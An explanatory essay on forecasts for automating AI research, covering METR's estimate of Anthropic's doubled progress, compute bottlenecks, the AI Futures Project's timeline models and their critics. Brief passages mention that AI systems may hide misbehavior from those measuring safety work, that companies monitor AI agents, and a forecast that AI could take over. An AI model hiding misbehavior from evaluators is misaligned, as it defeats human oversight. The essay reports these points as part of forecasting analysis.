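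In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to estimate how well labor can replace compute. Their basic analysis found that it could do so easily, but when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, it could hardly do so at all. Their results leave the question open, because the answer depends on what kind of experiments progress requires.

Steve Newman's essay on *AI 2027* used Amdahl's law to make a more general argument about bottlenecks. The scenario's takeoff forecast projected that AI progress would be 250 times as fast once a superintelligent AI researcher existed. At that speed, if even 0.4% of the original work still took as long as before, that work alone would use up all the available time.

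Newman dropped this objection for human tasks once he accepted that the milestones cover everything researchers do. But a three-week training run isn't a human task, so the wait remains however a superhuman AI researcher is defined. The forecasters had allowed for such waits.

AIs doing research could still get more from each run. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much chip time as the best human expert to reach the same result, which is like having more than twice as many chips. AI might also stop bad experiments sooner or find bugs before a run begins. These gains ease the bottleneck, but by Amdahl's law, any experiments that can't be skipped would still limit the overall speedup.

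How far extra labor can replace compute is a matter of the elasticity of substitution, the same quantity Kwa varied for code. Suppose labor and experiment compute start out equally important and compute is then held fixed. Software progress speeds up as follows:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
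| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 5.3 times | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times | No limit |

If METR is right about Anthropic and added labor caused most of the speedup, the elasticity can't be 0.5. Doubling overall progress required software to improve about 2.67 times as fast, which is more than the 0.5 row allows with any amount of labor. The other two rows both fit. With about ten times the labor, they predict software progress at 2.7 and 3.2 times the old rate, a difference far too small to detect in METR's data. With a thousand times the labor, their predictions differ by a factor of four.

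Davidson reaches a similar conclusion. He writes that a doubling without a compute bottleneck rules out the strong bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse, but that bottlenecks that appear "a bit later on" were always the most plausible kind. He made only a minor change to his view of how well labor can substitute for compute, but raised his estimate of how much labor better AI supplies by much more.

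Davidson also thinks the recent acceleration shows that research effort pays off better than he had assumed, since some of it came from advances such as reinforcement learning and not from more effort. If nostalgebraist is right that AI did not cause the acceleration, then AI is adding less labor than METR believes, but each unit of research effort must be producing more progress. Either way, at least one part of the feedback loop is stronger than Davidson had thought. Overall, he now considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely, but still far from inevitable.

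### METR found no clear bottleneck

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz writes that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

This is useful evidence about the near future because METR had access to training data, forecasts and the researchers themselves, who would be among the first to notice if they had more ideas than chips to test them on. It makes a ceiling just above the current pace unlikely. It also counts against Davidson's worry that many important algorithms work only at larger scales, since researchers should already have started to notice a shortage of scale.

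But a year is a short period, and full automation would bring much larger changes. Going from 10 to 1,000 times the labor would put far more pressure on compute than Anthropic has experienced. A shortage of chips can also go unnoticed while something else is limiting research. The researcher who used to skip experiments because they took two days to code would have run too few to notice one. Today, the time people need to choose experiments and check results may be limiting the demand for chips in the same way.

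Anthropic's compute also kept growing while METR was measuring, but the argument about a software explosion concerns what happens when compute stops growing. Davidson's conclusion about strong bottlenecks depends on labor having caused most of the speedup. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew along with AI's contribution, the past year is much weaker evidence of how far labor alone could speed up progress. An elasticity of 0.5 would then be possible after all, because doubling labor and compute together doubles software progress at any elasticity. The debate therefore depends almost as much on how fast Anthropic's experiment compute grew in the year to October 2026 as on how fast its models improved.

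## When do forecasters expect each milestone?

In November 2026, all the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. The forecasters moved their dates earlier mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly due to AI. Much of the evidence for AI's share of that increase is secret, and several other forecasters think 2027 is too early.

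### Extending a trend in 2025

The April 2025 forecast was about when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive, and its simpler method extrapolated METR's time horizons. In March 2025 the best model could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought an SC would need a horizon of a month and a half, or about 250 working hours. That is 1,000 times longer than 15 minutes, so reaching it would take about ten doublings, or 45 months, ending in December 2028.

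Both forecasters thought the doublings might speed up, since an AI that can manage a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month one. Lifland gave this a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. In the simulations with this speedup, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the same ten doublings took 29 months and ended in August 2027. The model then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one because companies have better AI than the public does, and shortened the timeline to account for AI's help with research.

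Their second method started from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best human scores, then added the time needed to get from there to doing real work at an AI company. Lifland's median estimates for the separate gaps add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Estimates from three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch add up to about 75 months. Lifland and FutureSearch disagreed most about how long AI would take to learn to work from a vague description without ready-made tests. Lifland estimated 6 months and FutureSearch estimated 18.

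The median forecasts for the superhuman coder were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch when they considered factors outside the forecasting models. FutureSearch (2025) later said it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters had.

None of these medians was 2027, the year the SC arrives in *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, although his median for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. It suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. Many news reports missed this, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* that they had never been confident of 2027.

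### A curve that reaches infinity

A physicist who blogs as titotal wrote the most detailed criticism of the 2025 model, focusing on its accelerating curve. If the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it doubles infinitely many times within 45 months and so becomes infinite in December 2028. This would happen even if the best AI of March 2025 could only do tasks lasting a billionth of a second.

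The simulation stops at the horizon an SC needs, so it never uses the infinite part of the curve, but the curve still has a large effect on the date. Lifland thought an SC would need a horizon of ten years, 80 times as long as Jurkovic's requirement. This disagreement, one of the largest between the forecasters, delays the milestone by 28 months, to April 2031, with steady doublings, but by only about 8 months on the accelerating curve.

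titotal wanted a model to have "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data" and thought this one had neither, according to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, expecting it to be just as shaky, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replied that it had never told people to trust the model completely, and that its own forecasters also used other evidence.

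That reply is fair to Lifland, whose personal median was later than his model's. In August 2026 he wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the model had given December 2028 but he had chosen 2030, partly because models tend to leave things out, and that 2030 now looked more accurate. But titotal was right that little evidence supported the curve. A handful of data points can fit steady doubling, accelerating doubling and many other curves, which give very different dates when extended a few years.

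### Three stages instead of one

The December 2025 model divides the whole route to superintelligence into three stages. AI first takes over coding, then matches the best human researchers in research taste, and finally does all the research. For the third stage, the model calculates how quickly better AI leads to still better AI. The model measures capability in effective compute, so forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder (AC) needs and how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows.

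Research taste determines how much a company learns from a limited number of experiments. In August 2026, Lifland's median assumption was that the best researcher's taste is worth about four times the median researcher's.

The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. According to the AI Futures Project, much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. For example, if the milestone were 48 months away without AI's help, making progress 1.5 times as fast on average would cut the wait to 32 months, while making it 1.1 times as fast would cut it only to about 44. Kokotajlo said his own date had moved less than the model's, from about 2027 to 2029.

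### Extrapolating uplift minus one

By August 2026 the forecasters wanted a better measure than time horizon and chose coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so they subtract 1 to get AI's contribution, which they assume grows exponentially. If uplift is 3, AI's contribution is 2. After one doubling the contribution is 4, and after two it is 8, so uplift is 9.

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the AC arrives. AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028.

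Kokotajlo got the doubling time partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, grew twelvefold, so it doubled about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good for its release date, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. People may exaggerate how much AI helps them, but if they exaggerate by a similar amount each time, the trend can still be about right. Kokotajlo chose five months because he gave weight to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower.

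The date depends heavily on current uplift, which nobody has measured well. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, the formula gives:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Date of the AC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | The top of METR's trial result, which METR considers too low | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey in April | September 2027 |

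In the full model, uplift grows faster as the AC approaches, because AI's help also speeds up AI development. The August version also includes the time it takes to train a new model after researchers find a better algorithm, which makes a very sudden takeoff less likely.

The forecasters also extrapolated time horizons and the leading company's revenue. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined benchmark score. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same date for the AC, and it made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the numbers for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland did look at those of the simple uplift model. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored their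 existing views.

The final forecasts also include each person's adjustments. Lifland chose a later date to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Early results from P-Zero Research also made him expect an AC somewhat sooner, because they suggested that Claude Opus 5 was as good as human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

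### How the dates moved

The forecasts first became later and then earlier. These are medians unless the table gives a probability:

| Forecast | Coding milestone | Later milestones | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC: Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030 | Kokotajlo: intelligence explosion in 2028 | First published forecast |
| December 2025 | AC: Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | Superintelligence about one year (Kokotajlo) or two years (Lifland) after the AC | Less help expected from AI before it can do all the coding |
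| April 2026 | AC: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | TED-AI about 1.5 years sooner than in December | Time horizons grew faster than expected |
| August 2026 | AC: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Kokotajlo: 50% chance of an SAR before 2029 | New estimates from uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | AC no later than the SAR | SAR likely in 2027, 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 | METR's estimate of AI's effect at Anthropic |

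The first change was larger than the dates suggest. Lifland moved from 2030 for a superhuman coder (SC) to 2032 for an automated coder (AC), even though an AC is easier to build. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. It also gave a little weight to the predictions of researchers at AI companies who kept expecting automated research sooner than the project did.

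The medians are very uncertain. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030. Since the August update, the project has stated that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for political slowdowns, but the forecasters admitted that they hadn't thought much about this and that some of them had assumed the opposite. If companies slow down and no SAR arrives in 2027, the November forecast will not have been wrong, but nobody will be able to check it.

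### How well has *AI 2027* held up?

The forecasters also estimate dates by comparing real events with their scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would start 32 months after April 2025 instead of 21, and would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

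The individual predictions varied in accuracy. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo found an error in a time-horizon graph they had published with the scenario. Time horizons had grown at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model.

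The average therefore depends on which predictions are counted and how they are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% by first grouping predictions into categories, and 75% by averaging the individual predictions, which they considered a worse method. By August 2026 their estimate was 70–90%. They also admitted that the scenario was wrong about mid-2026 in other ways. China had not, as far as they knew, merged its AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario had assumed.

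The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that uplift, the prediction closest to the scenario's central claim, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores, data center construction and other things that don't directly measure what AI can do in practice. Kokotajlo replied that revenue had since passed the scenario's prediction. Revenue is decent evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show how much AI speeds up AI research, so his reply only partly answers the objection.

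### How a doubling became 1.7

The forecasters revised their dates again five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues concluded from those findings that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate.

Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. METR's benchmark data show a pace of 1.9, which is 0.9 above the baseline of 1. METR attributed about 80% of that increase to AI, or about 0.7, which makes the AI-driven pace about 1.7. But METR's estimates of the overall pace range from 1.3 to 3, so the same 80% share gives an AI-driven pace between about 1.2 and 2.6. That range extends from AI having had little effect to AI having already changed AI research more than almost anyone predicted.

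Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, which had the fastest progress of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a pace of 1.7 by November 2026. The forecasters used their model to reproduce the approximate course of *AI 2027*, and in that reproduction the pace reached 1.7 in about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The actual pace reached 1.7 five months earlier than in the scenario.

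In February the same forecasters had judged AI's help with research to be far behind the scenario. Part of the reversal may be real, since the November models were much better. But the evidence also changed, because the February judgment was the forecasters' own estimate of uplift, while the later one was inferred from benchmark scores and METR's guess about their cause. Probably nobody can measure uplift well yet, given that the assessment moved from far behind schedule to five months ahead in nine months.

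### The November methods

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of the SAR in several ways:

| Method | What it extends | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Uplift reported by staff, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
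| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each further point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Feedback from better software, assuming it sustains itself | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The taste method estimates when AI will match the judgment of a staff of top researchers if progress continues at its recent pace. It gives July 2027 using the forecasters' best guesses and September when their uncertainty is included. This is one of the more persuasive results because it includes no further acceleration, and so does not require an intelligence explosion to have begun. However, it assumes that taste will improve steadily as benchmark scores rise.

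The automation-level method extends the trend in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. None of the work in the index had reached full automation, the level an SAR would need, so the method has to assume that the trend continues beyond the data.

The fourth method gives two dates because its forecast depends on how much AI was already helping a year earlier. If the staff's reports of their own uplift are accurate, the SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI provided no meaningful help a year earlier, all of the speedup has come since then, so AI's effect must be growing faster and the date is July.

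The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Model. The forecasters ran the model many times with different assumptions and kept the runs in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Half of those runs produced an SAR by February 2027. In the typical run they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026.

Filtering works well if the model is basically right and only its numbers were wrong. But even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a pace this fast less than a 4% chance. The surviving runs therefore come from the extreme end of the forecasts, where assumptions tend to favor rapid automation, so the next steps are rapid too. If Anthropic sped up for a reason the model leaves out, the filter selects the wrong assumptions. The forecasters found that also requiring a pace of 1.2 in May 2026 made the SAR arrive later, because it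 ruled out many of the runs with the fastest growth. They investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

Five of the six methods can give 2027, but they aren't independent. Several use Anthropic's data, and a wrong estimate of AI's share of the acceleration would affect more than one. The method that relies most directly on researchers' reports of their own uplift gives 2028, and the forecasters think those reports may be too high. But most of the simpler methods leave out further speedup from automation, so their dates could be too late.

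### Objections to the November forecast

The November forecast relies partly on evidence that Anthropic had METR redact. According to 凤凰网, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that a public graph supports the 1.9-fold rise in benchmark progress, but that much less public evidence supports AI's 80% share or the AI-driven pace of 1.7 calculated from it. If AI's share were 40%, the same calculation would give a pace of only about 1.4.

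In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) explains why he became less comfortable with METR's findings after largely endorsing them at first. His first objection concerns TED-AI more than the SAR. METR's study of how much AI speeds up AI research is no evidence that an AI able to do that research could quickly build one that is expert at everything else. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often think collecting data in other fields will cause the delay, and nothing in METR's report should change their minds. The objection is sound, and makes the project's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 harder to defend than its date for the SAR.

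He also doubts that AI's effect on labor is as large as METR's estimate requires. He had earlier calculated that a sevenfold labor uplift could explain an AI-driven pace of about 1.6. By Greenblatt's formula, a sevenfold uplift makes software progress 2.9 times as fast, and losing 91% of the compute for experiments would cancel that gain. If so, Anthropic should prefer losing that much compute to losing its best AI models. Tadepalli calculates that it should also prefer losing 98% of its researchers, and suspects that Anthropic's staff would disagree with both.

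OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median answer was to give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He expects the true uplift to be slightly higher.

The comparison with GPT-5.2 leaves out whatever help that model already gave, so 1.3 understates AI's total uplift. But METR measured an acceleration since October 2025, when researchers already had fairly good AI, so the *increase* in uplift is close to what we need to explain that acceleration. A bigger weakness is that OpenAI's researchers were imagining a trade they had never made. They may have underestimated how much they depend on newer models, just as Anthropic's staff may have overestimated their speedup. The survey still makes a sevenfold increase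 within a year hard to believe, at least at OpenAI.

If AI's effect on labor was smaller, added compute for experiments could explain some of the acceleration. Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual growth rate of this compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no change in how much AI helps.

Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is Google DeepMind's recovery. Many observers, himself included, had stopped counting the company among the leaders because they thought its internal models were too weak to keep up. By November 2026 its new Gemini models were competitive again. If AI assistance largely determined who made progress, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. This evidence is only suggestive, because Google may have made up for weaker assistance with more chips or better ideas. Tadepalli also concedes that a gap between the companies' unreleased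 models probably remains.

### Other forecasts

Surveys about automating AI research long predate *AI 2027*. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers several times, asking when various jobs, including "AI researcher," would be automated. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could take over every occupation by 2116. These two milestones are nearly the same, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how the researchers understood the questions.

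In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study that asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, how likely a threefold acceleration of AI progress was. Even when told to assume that tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts gave a median probability of 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would hardly have changed their forecasts, because many of them already expected such scores by 2027. Both groups evidently thought AI could become very good at research without making overall progress much faster.

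Greenblatt was also cautious in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He saw no particular reason to expect qualitatively faster progress over the next two years, though he thought time horizons might grow slightly faster than exponentially. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but considered it unlikely to come true.

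Forecasters' records since then give some reason to take early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it was reasonable to expect it within six to eighteen months.

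This doesn't contradict the finding that *AI 2027* was too fast, since that scenario was deliberately written as a fast case. But forecasters expected too much progress on some measures even in 2025. Participants in the AI Digest's forecasting survey, the subject of Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, and the best model scored 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. A good record on benchmarks or revenue is also only indirect evidence of skill at predicting when an SAR will arrive, and no one's forecasts of that have been tested yet.

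In November 2026, several prominent commentators moved their forecasts earlier. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as expected rather than possible. But he would be surprised if nobody had built something close to an SAR by the end of 2028, assuming no one slows down. His forecast therefore differs from the AI Futures Project's by about a year, less than the two years by which Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about the AC in August.

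## Is automating AI research a sharper milestone than automating science?

A milestone is sharp if people who see the same evidence agree on whether AI has reached it. Automating AI research is a sharper milestone than automating science as a whole, because AI research is one kind of work, done at the frontier by a few companies that can track it closely. But most people can't see the best evidence. By autumn 2026 they could say with some confidence that AI had reached the level of a research intern but not that of a superhuman AI researcher, and they still disagreed about much of what lay between.

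To date the automation of science, we have to decide how to combine a theorem, a drug trial and a survey of coral reefs into one measure of progress. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests using the speed of progress in physical technology. She imagines AI that can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and industrial chemistry. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. People can check this progress by testing the products, such as batteries. But the result depends on how much weight batteries get compared with spacecraft, and nobody would know it until the technology had started to change.

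### The case for AI research, tested

AI research needs no laboratory for handling chemicals or living cells. Chan and colleagues write that running an experiment can sometimes be as simple as running the code. An AI with excellent ideas about chemistry might still achieve little because it has to wait for slow robots, and people could then disagree about whether it had automated chemistry. Physical limits would be a much weaker explanation for an AI's poor results in AI research. This distinguishes AI research from chemistry but not from mathematics, which needs even less equipment. AI research isn't purely digital, though. People install and repair the chips, and companies pay specialists to write and judge training data. Anyone who counts those jobs as AI research will date its full automation later.

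AI research is also concentrated. Anthropic could sample 15,000 tasks from its own records to estimate how much of its research AI does, but nobody could do that for biology, which is spread over thousands of universities, hospitals and companies. The records should improve as AI does more of the work. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems leave logs, written reasoning and other traces that make their work easier to audit than a person's. Companies can also monitor AI agents continuously, and human researchers would not accept being monitored that way.

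However, a log of what agents did doesn't show whether their work helped. Chan and colleagues found little data on the consequences of automation, such as how often AI's mistakes get past human reviewers. Outsiders also see only what the companies choose to release, which CSET describes as "patchy, voluntary releases of information". So the concentration of the work makes the milestone sharper for the companies and any auditors they let in, but not necessarily for anyone else.

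AI research also has the advantage of faster feedback. Many AI experiments produce a score within days, while a drug trial can take years. But AI is best at work that people can check quickly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The prediction covered only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, it predicted tasks that would take a person hours or days.

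A full researcher, unlike an intern, can judge whether a research program deserves a year's supply of chips, and nobody can score that kind of judgment in a week. Quick scores therefore make the early milestones sharper than the late ones, and a forecaster who relies on these scores may think the late milestones are closer than they are. Quick scores also favor capabilities work over safety work, where, as Chan and colleagues note, AI systems may hide misbehavior from the people measuring it. A company could automate most of its capabilities work and still need people for much of its safety research.

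The AI Futures Project's definitions rely on a different advantage, which is that an AI company uses its own product. If its AI does poor research, the company's own work suffers, so its choice between human researchers and AI should show how useful the AI is. Staffing at a university is less informative because a professor may keep students in the laboratory to teach them, which is part of the job.

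No company has to make an all-or-nothing choice between its staff and its AI, and that hypothetical choice can be posed in more than one way. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) defines AI R&D as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls that figure "pretty arbitrary" and contrasts full automation with a much earlier milestone, "adequacy", when AI can make any progress at all without people. No major sector of the economy has reached adequacy. In farming, for example, tractors would stand idle and people would starve if nobody could do the work.

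Suppose a company makes 100 units of progress a year with its staff and AI together. AI alone would make 10, and a team of the world's best researchers without AI would make 8. The AI has passed adequacy, and because the company would choose it over the best human team, it also roughly counts as a superhuman AI researcher. But firing the staff would cut progress by 90%. Cotra's definition of full automation requires AI alone to make more than 75 units, so the company is far from meeting it. Two people could agree on every fact about this company and still disagree about whether it had automated its research. Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

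The remaining argument is that progress in AI research could speed up further progress. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* singles out AI R&D because automating it could make AI progress much faster and quickly lead to far more capable systems. An AI that is superhuman at chemistry would make better chemicals, but those wouldn't directly help build an AI that is better at chemistry.

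This is a good reason to care about the milestone, but it doesn't make it sharp. Mowshowitz points out that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, though he finds it useful to speak of a point when people are increasingly out of the loop and each advance clearly speeds up the next. Such feedback could begin before AI does all the research, as it may have at Anthropic, and could fade after full automation if chips run short. Finding out whether progress is speeding itself up requires measuring its pace over time, not just knowing that a company prefers AI to its staff.

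### Autumn 2026 by six definitions

The table applies six of the milestones to the evidence available by early December 2026.

| Milestone | What it requires | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern | AI carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days | Met | OpenAI announced it in September, by a lenient definition and its own measurements |
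| AL4 (AI leads) | AI completes most of a task from a general request | Met for some work | Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's measured AI R&D in August, according to IT之家 |
| AL5 (full autonomy) | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | Not met | None of Anthropic's measured work had reached it |
| Automated coder | The leading company would rather lose its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Not met | Forecasters still expected it in the future, and no company had reported this preference |
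| Doubled progress | Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as both of its policy's baselines, plausibly due in large part to AI | Disputed | Cotra judged on November 6 that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic had written on November 2 only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but announced on November 10 that it had met it, partly because of progress it expected. METR's central estimates of past progress don't clearly satisfy both baselines |
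| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would choose AI alone over the world's best researchers without AI | Not met | Lifland and colleagues expected it in 2027 |

It is hard to judge whether a company has reached AL4 because the level describes a single task. Nobody has said what share of the work AI must lead before a company's research as a whole counts as AI-led. If the threshold is half, Anthropic had not reached it in August. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

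The judgment that a milestone has not been met is least certain for the automated coder. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model sped up their work about twelvefold, and Kokotajlo expects coding to be sped up about twentyfold when the milestone arrives. The staff may well have overestimated. But if they were right, and the gain in coding was larger than in the rest of their work, Anthropic could have been close to the milestone or past it without anyone outside the company being able to tell.

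### The choices behind the disagreements

People judge the same AI differently depending on which tasks they count, what they compare it with, what they measure and how much supervision they allow.

OpenAI's definition of an AI research intern covers only well-defined tasks, while a superhuman AI researcher has to do everything human researchers do. The same models can therefore meet the first definition and fall far short of the second. The tasks that make up research also change. Chan and colleagues expect that as AI does more of the research, people may spend more of their time verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. Someone using a list of tasks from 2024 might declare AI research automated while a company's researchers are still working full time checking experiments.

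Forecasters and companies have measured AI against a skilled researcher, a company's own engineers, the world's best researchers and the company's own past progress. Only the last doesn't involve human ability, and it can give a very different answer. If a company acquired a superhuman AI researcher just as it ran short of chips, it could do without its human researchers, but its progress might not double. Anthropic was in roughly the opposite position in autumn 2026. Its progress had apparently doubled, but none of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

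The choice of measure matters just as much. METR (2026) surveyed AI users separately about speed (how much less time tasks take) and value (what respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable). If an agent takes five minutes to make a chart that would have taken a person five hours, the speed-up is 60-fold, but the gain in value may be close to zero if nobody would have bothered to make the chart by hand. Speed can also understate AI's contribution when AI helps people take on more valuable work. The amount of code written is a poor measure for similar reasons, and Kwa points out that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research.

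Supervision is a less obvious problem. OpenAI's intern works under human direction, and people still supervise AI at AL4. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher OpenAI wants by March 2028 would set its own research questions, but OpenAI also says it would work under human supervision. Both can be true if the AI chooses the questions and people approve them.

At AL5, people have little or no involvement, so reaching it depends on what a company permits as well as what its AI can do. Anthropic told investors in November that it had no plan to let Claude build future frontier models without meaningful human oversight. If it keeps to that, some of its research may never reach AL5, however capable Claude becomes. An observer who waits for AL5 could then miss the arrival of an AI able to do all the work. The AI Futures Project's milestones avoid this problem because they depend on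 what a company would prefer rather than what it permits.

### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anyone with the right training can check a published mathematical proof, no matter who wrote it or how, and a computer can check it if it is in a formal language. Experiments in other sciences are harder to verify, but another laboratory can usually try to repeat them. But the evidence about automating AI research is mostly inside companies that define the milestone, take the measurements and decide what to publish.

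Outsiders can test a company's models once it releases them, as TasteVal did. With a suitable set of tasks, they could check much of OpenAI's claim to have an intern. Such tests come late, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. No test of a model can establish how fast a company's research is moving or how much its staff depend on AI, so doubled progress and the automated coder are the hardest milestones for outsiders to check.

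METR's work at Anthropic shows how much can stay hidden even when a company cooperates. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic shared in confidence to support its February 2026 risk report. The list includes an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating its research, and the questions in its staff survey. METR had criticized how Anthropic framed the survey, but readers could not see the questions and judge for themselves.

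For its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's own findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can at least tell which conclusions they have to take on trust. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

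Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be so, but much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and METR wrote that its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain. Secrecy does more damage here than it would with a proof, because a few competent readers can settle whether a proof is correct. It helps to have many readers with different assumptions examine ambiguous evidence, but only METR's small team and Anthropic's staff could see all of it in this case.

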